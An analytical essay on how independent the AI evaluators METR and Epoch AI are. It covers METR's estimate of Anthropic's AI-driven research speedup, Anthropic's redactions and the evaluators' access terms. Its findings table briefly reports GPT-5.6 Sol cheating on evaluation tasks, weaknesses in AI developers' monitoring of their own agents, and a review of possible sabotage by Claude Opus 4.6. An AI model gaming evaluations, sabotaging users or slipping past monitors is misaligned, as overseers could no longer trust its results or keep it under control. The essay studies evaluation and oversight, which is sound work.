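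METR's estimate of a 1.9-times speedup on the AECI, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, depends on its choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speedup. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, an explanation that favors Anthropic. METR published the range and both explanations, so readers can see how much the headline figure depends on judgment.

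METR gave little weight to the most dramatic evidence it received. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them 12 times as productive on average, about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees had answered with little thought and because one person's productivity gain is not the whole company's. If METR had wanted to alarm the public or flatter Anthropic, it could have made much more of the polls.

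#### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information. In the public version, METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

METR kept the right to disclose how much access it had received, whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. It could also freely state its broadest conclusions about risk. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

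Redactions do more harm when the evidence is ambiguous, because readers must then trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR says that much of the hidden data had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Infobae reports that METR itself thinks this requires more trust than is ideal.

METR's earlier work with developers served readers better. In spring 2026 it assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its nonpublic evidence METR might publish, but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's announcement. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, beyond the gaps it had marked, the companies had withheld nothing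 important to its conclusions. The subject may explain some of the difference, because a company can discuss whether its agents might misbehave without revealing how it trains them, but explaining why its research got faster would tell competitors what they want to know.

#### The two versions of the August report

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

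The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but misleading, because "less than two" could also mean 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the speedup, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story published by KSL.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

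#### Critics and defenders

Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence for it. Six weeks before the report, Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders should have to trust only an evaluator's honesty, not its scientific judgment. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell the good evaluators from the bad, and a company gains less from hiring a friendly one. METR's conclusions about Anthropic fall well short of this standard, and METR has acknowledged that the report doesn't make its evidence transparent.

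Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the company in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said that details about what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR is worried about. He also said METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions.

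The roadmap argument is reasonable for training methods but weaker for the size of the speedup, because a competitor who learns that Anthropic is moving 1.97 times as fast doesn't learn how. Yet METR says the redactions also limited how precisely it could report its acceleration estimates. Precise figures might still reveal something in combination, and outsiders can't judge that without seeing them.

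Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting a report at all, and he gives Anthropic credit for letting METR in. He also supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. With the full report, Congress could check METR's reasoning without publishing the company's secrets.

Anthropic had already agreed to narrower redaction rights for other work. On 15 October it announced that METR would have access much like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools. METR can publish its assessments without approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether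 it thinks a redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article.

McCandlish says that the review of research speed began before this arrangement and is separate from it. METR's next reports from inside Anthropic will show whether the narrower terms make a difference. That will depend largely on how broadly Anthropic interprets "model architecture", since some of the evidence METR saw concerned the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods.

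### Findings that developers would not have chosen

METR and Epoch have both repeatedly published findings that embarrass the companies they work with, which is some evidence that they remain independent. In early 2025, for example, METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of the tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, but believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster.

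METR (2026) also criticized Anthropic's own safety arguments, judging in May 2026 that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of automated research. After Anthropic planned changes, METR published an updated review next to the original, with an appendix on the differences. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also separates the public and nonpublic evidence METR relied on.

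| Date | Published by | Finding | Who would have disliked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | Epoch AI | The public o3 solved about 10% of FrontierMath, against the 25.2% OpenAI had announced | OpenAI |
| Jul 2025 | METR | AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower | Companies selling coding tools |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | xAI's charts for Grok 4 used a Python tool on competitions meant to be done by hand | xAI |
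| Mar 2026 | METR | Several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | METR | Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | About a third of FrontierMath's problems had fatal errors | Epoch itself, and OpenAI as owner |
| Jun 2026 | METR | Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol left no time horizon METR could stand behind | OpenAI |
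| Sep 2026 | Epoch AI | GPT-6 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering | OpenAI |
| Oct 2026 | METR, with Redwood Research | A number of new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents | OpenAI |
| Nov 2026 | METR | Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by July | Anthropic |

Some of METR's findings are favorable. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

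The list is good evidence that neither group avoids publishing bad news, but it can't show what they left out. If METR had softened a conclusion to keep its access, the public would have seen only the softened version. Some of the findings also did the companies little harm. Weaknesses in a monitoring system are embarrassing, but Anthropic and OpenAI had invited METR to look for them and could then fix them.

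Even METR's main finding about Anthropic may not have been unwelcome to the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in September that AI companies should slow down, and a doubling of his own company's pace supports his case. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like fast progress. But METR also published a statement that its public report had understated the speedup, which can't have pleased a company about to go public.

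According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is a better sign that it wasn't just confirming what it already believed. The 2025 trial also went against expectations, because machine learning specialists had predicted that AI would make the programmers 38% faster. That major result suited neither AI developers nor people who fear rapid AI progress, who presumably include many of METR's donors.

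Epoch's list has to be read differently because Epoch has had contracts with OpenAI. OpenAI remained a client after the low o3 score, so Epoch had reason to expect that it could publish a bad score without losing the customer. None of Epoch's findings has stopped an OpenAI launch, so it is unclear what would happen if one did.

### Does access make evaluators dependent?

METR is more independent than an accountant in that it doesn't take money from the companies it examines, but its position is less secure. The law generally requires a company with public shareholders to have an auditor, so a company that dismisses one has to find another. An AI developer that falls out with METR can stop inviting it. The White House accord that Anthropic and five other companies signed in September includes a voluntary pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

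Under the test of independence in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criteria. Its operational independence is less clear, since its six embedded staff work in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's laptops, with tools that Anthropic can switch off. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and, unlike a bank regulator, has no legal powers over the company.

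Anthropic also decides what kind of access each evaluator gets. UA.News describes three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish freely. Only METR has the top level. If Anthropic changed an evaluator's level after a report, others would infer what kind of report it wanted.

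So far the record contradicts this fear. METR criticized Anthropic's risk report in May, and in August Anthropic gave METR more data than ever before. Anthropic may want a credible critic, or it may have found the criticism bearable. It would behave the same way in either case until a finding seriously hurt the company.

The best argument for accepting such terms is that some facts can't be learned otherwise. METR had to read the private August report to find that the public one understated the speedup. It also saw three unreleased models from the previous six months, and adding them raised the estimated speedup from the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card to 1.9.

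That argument supports accepting redactions, but it doesn't show that they had to be so large. An evaluator that withdraws loses both access and influence, and companies know this when they bargain. Evaluators could strengthen their position by agreeing on common minimum terms, such as the right to publish any overall estimate. A developer that rejected those terms would then have trouble finding a respected replacement. The White House accord may help, because a company that has promised outside evaluation needs a credible evaluator.

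Epoch's scores and METR's time horizon depend much less on developers, since both groups can test a public model without its maker's approval. So as far as independence goes, a forecaster can trust a published horizon or an ECI score more than a judgment about what is happening inside a company.

### How outsiders treat the two groups

Citations affect how independent an evaluator appears only if people notice them, and the recorded reactions come mostly from people with a stake in the matter. Some policymakers treat METR as an expert witness. In September 2026, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on AI agent incidents. METR also provides technical help to the European AI Office and works with the UK AI Security Institute. Sacks's criticism shows that others in government see it as part of Anthropic's circle.

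The investment firm Sequoia relied on METR's trend when it predicted ever more capable agents. Journalists have also featured the chart prominently. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes days when the whole technology world seems to wait for the graph's next update. Neither example suggests much worry about METR's neutrality, but an investor who likes a trend has little reason to question its source.

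Epoch has lost trust more clearly than METR, but the cause was OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath and the secrecy about it. The loss also began before launch posts regularly included FrontierMath scores, so it is weak evidence of how citations in launch posts affect trust. An experiment could separate the effect of citations from the effect of funding. Researchers could show some readers an Epoch score in a launch post and others the same score on Epoch's own site, tell half of each group who paid for the benchmark, and then ask everyone how much they trust Epoch.
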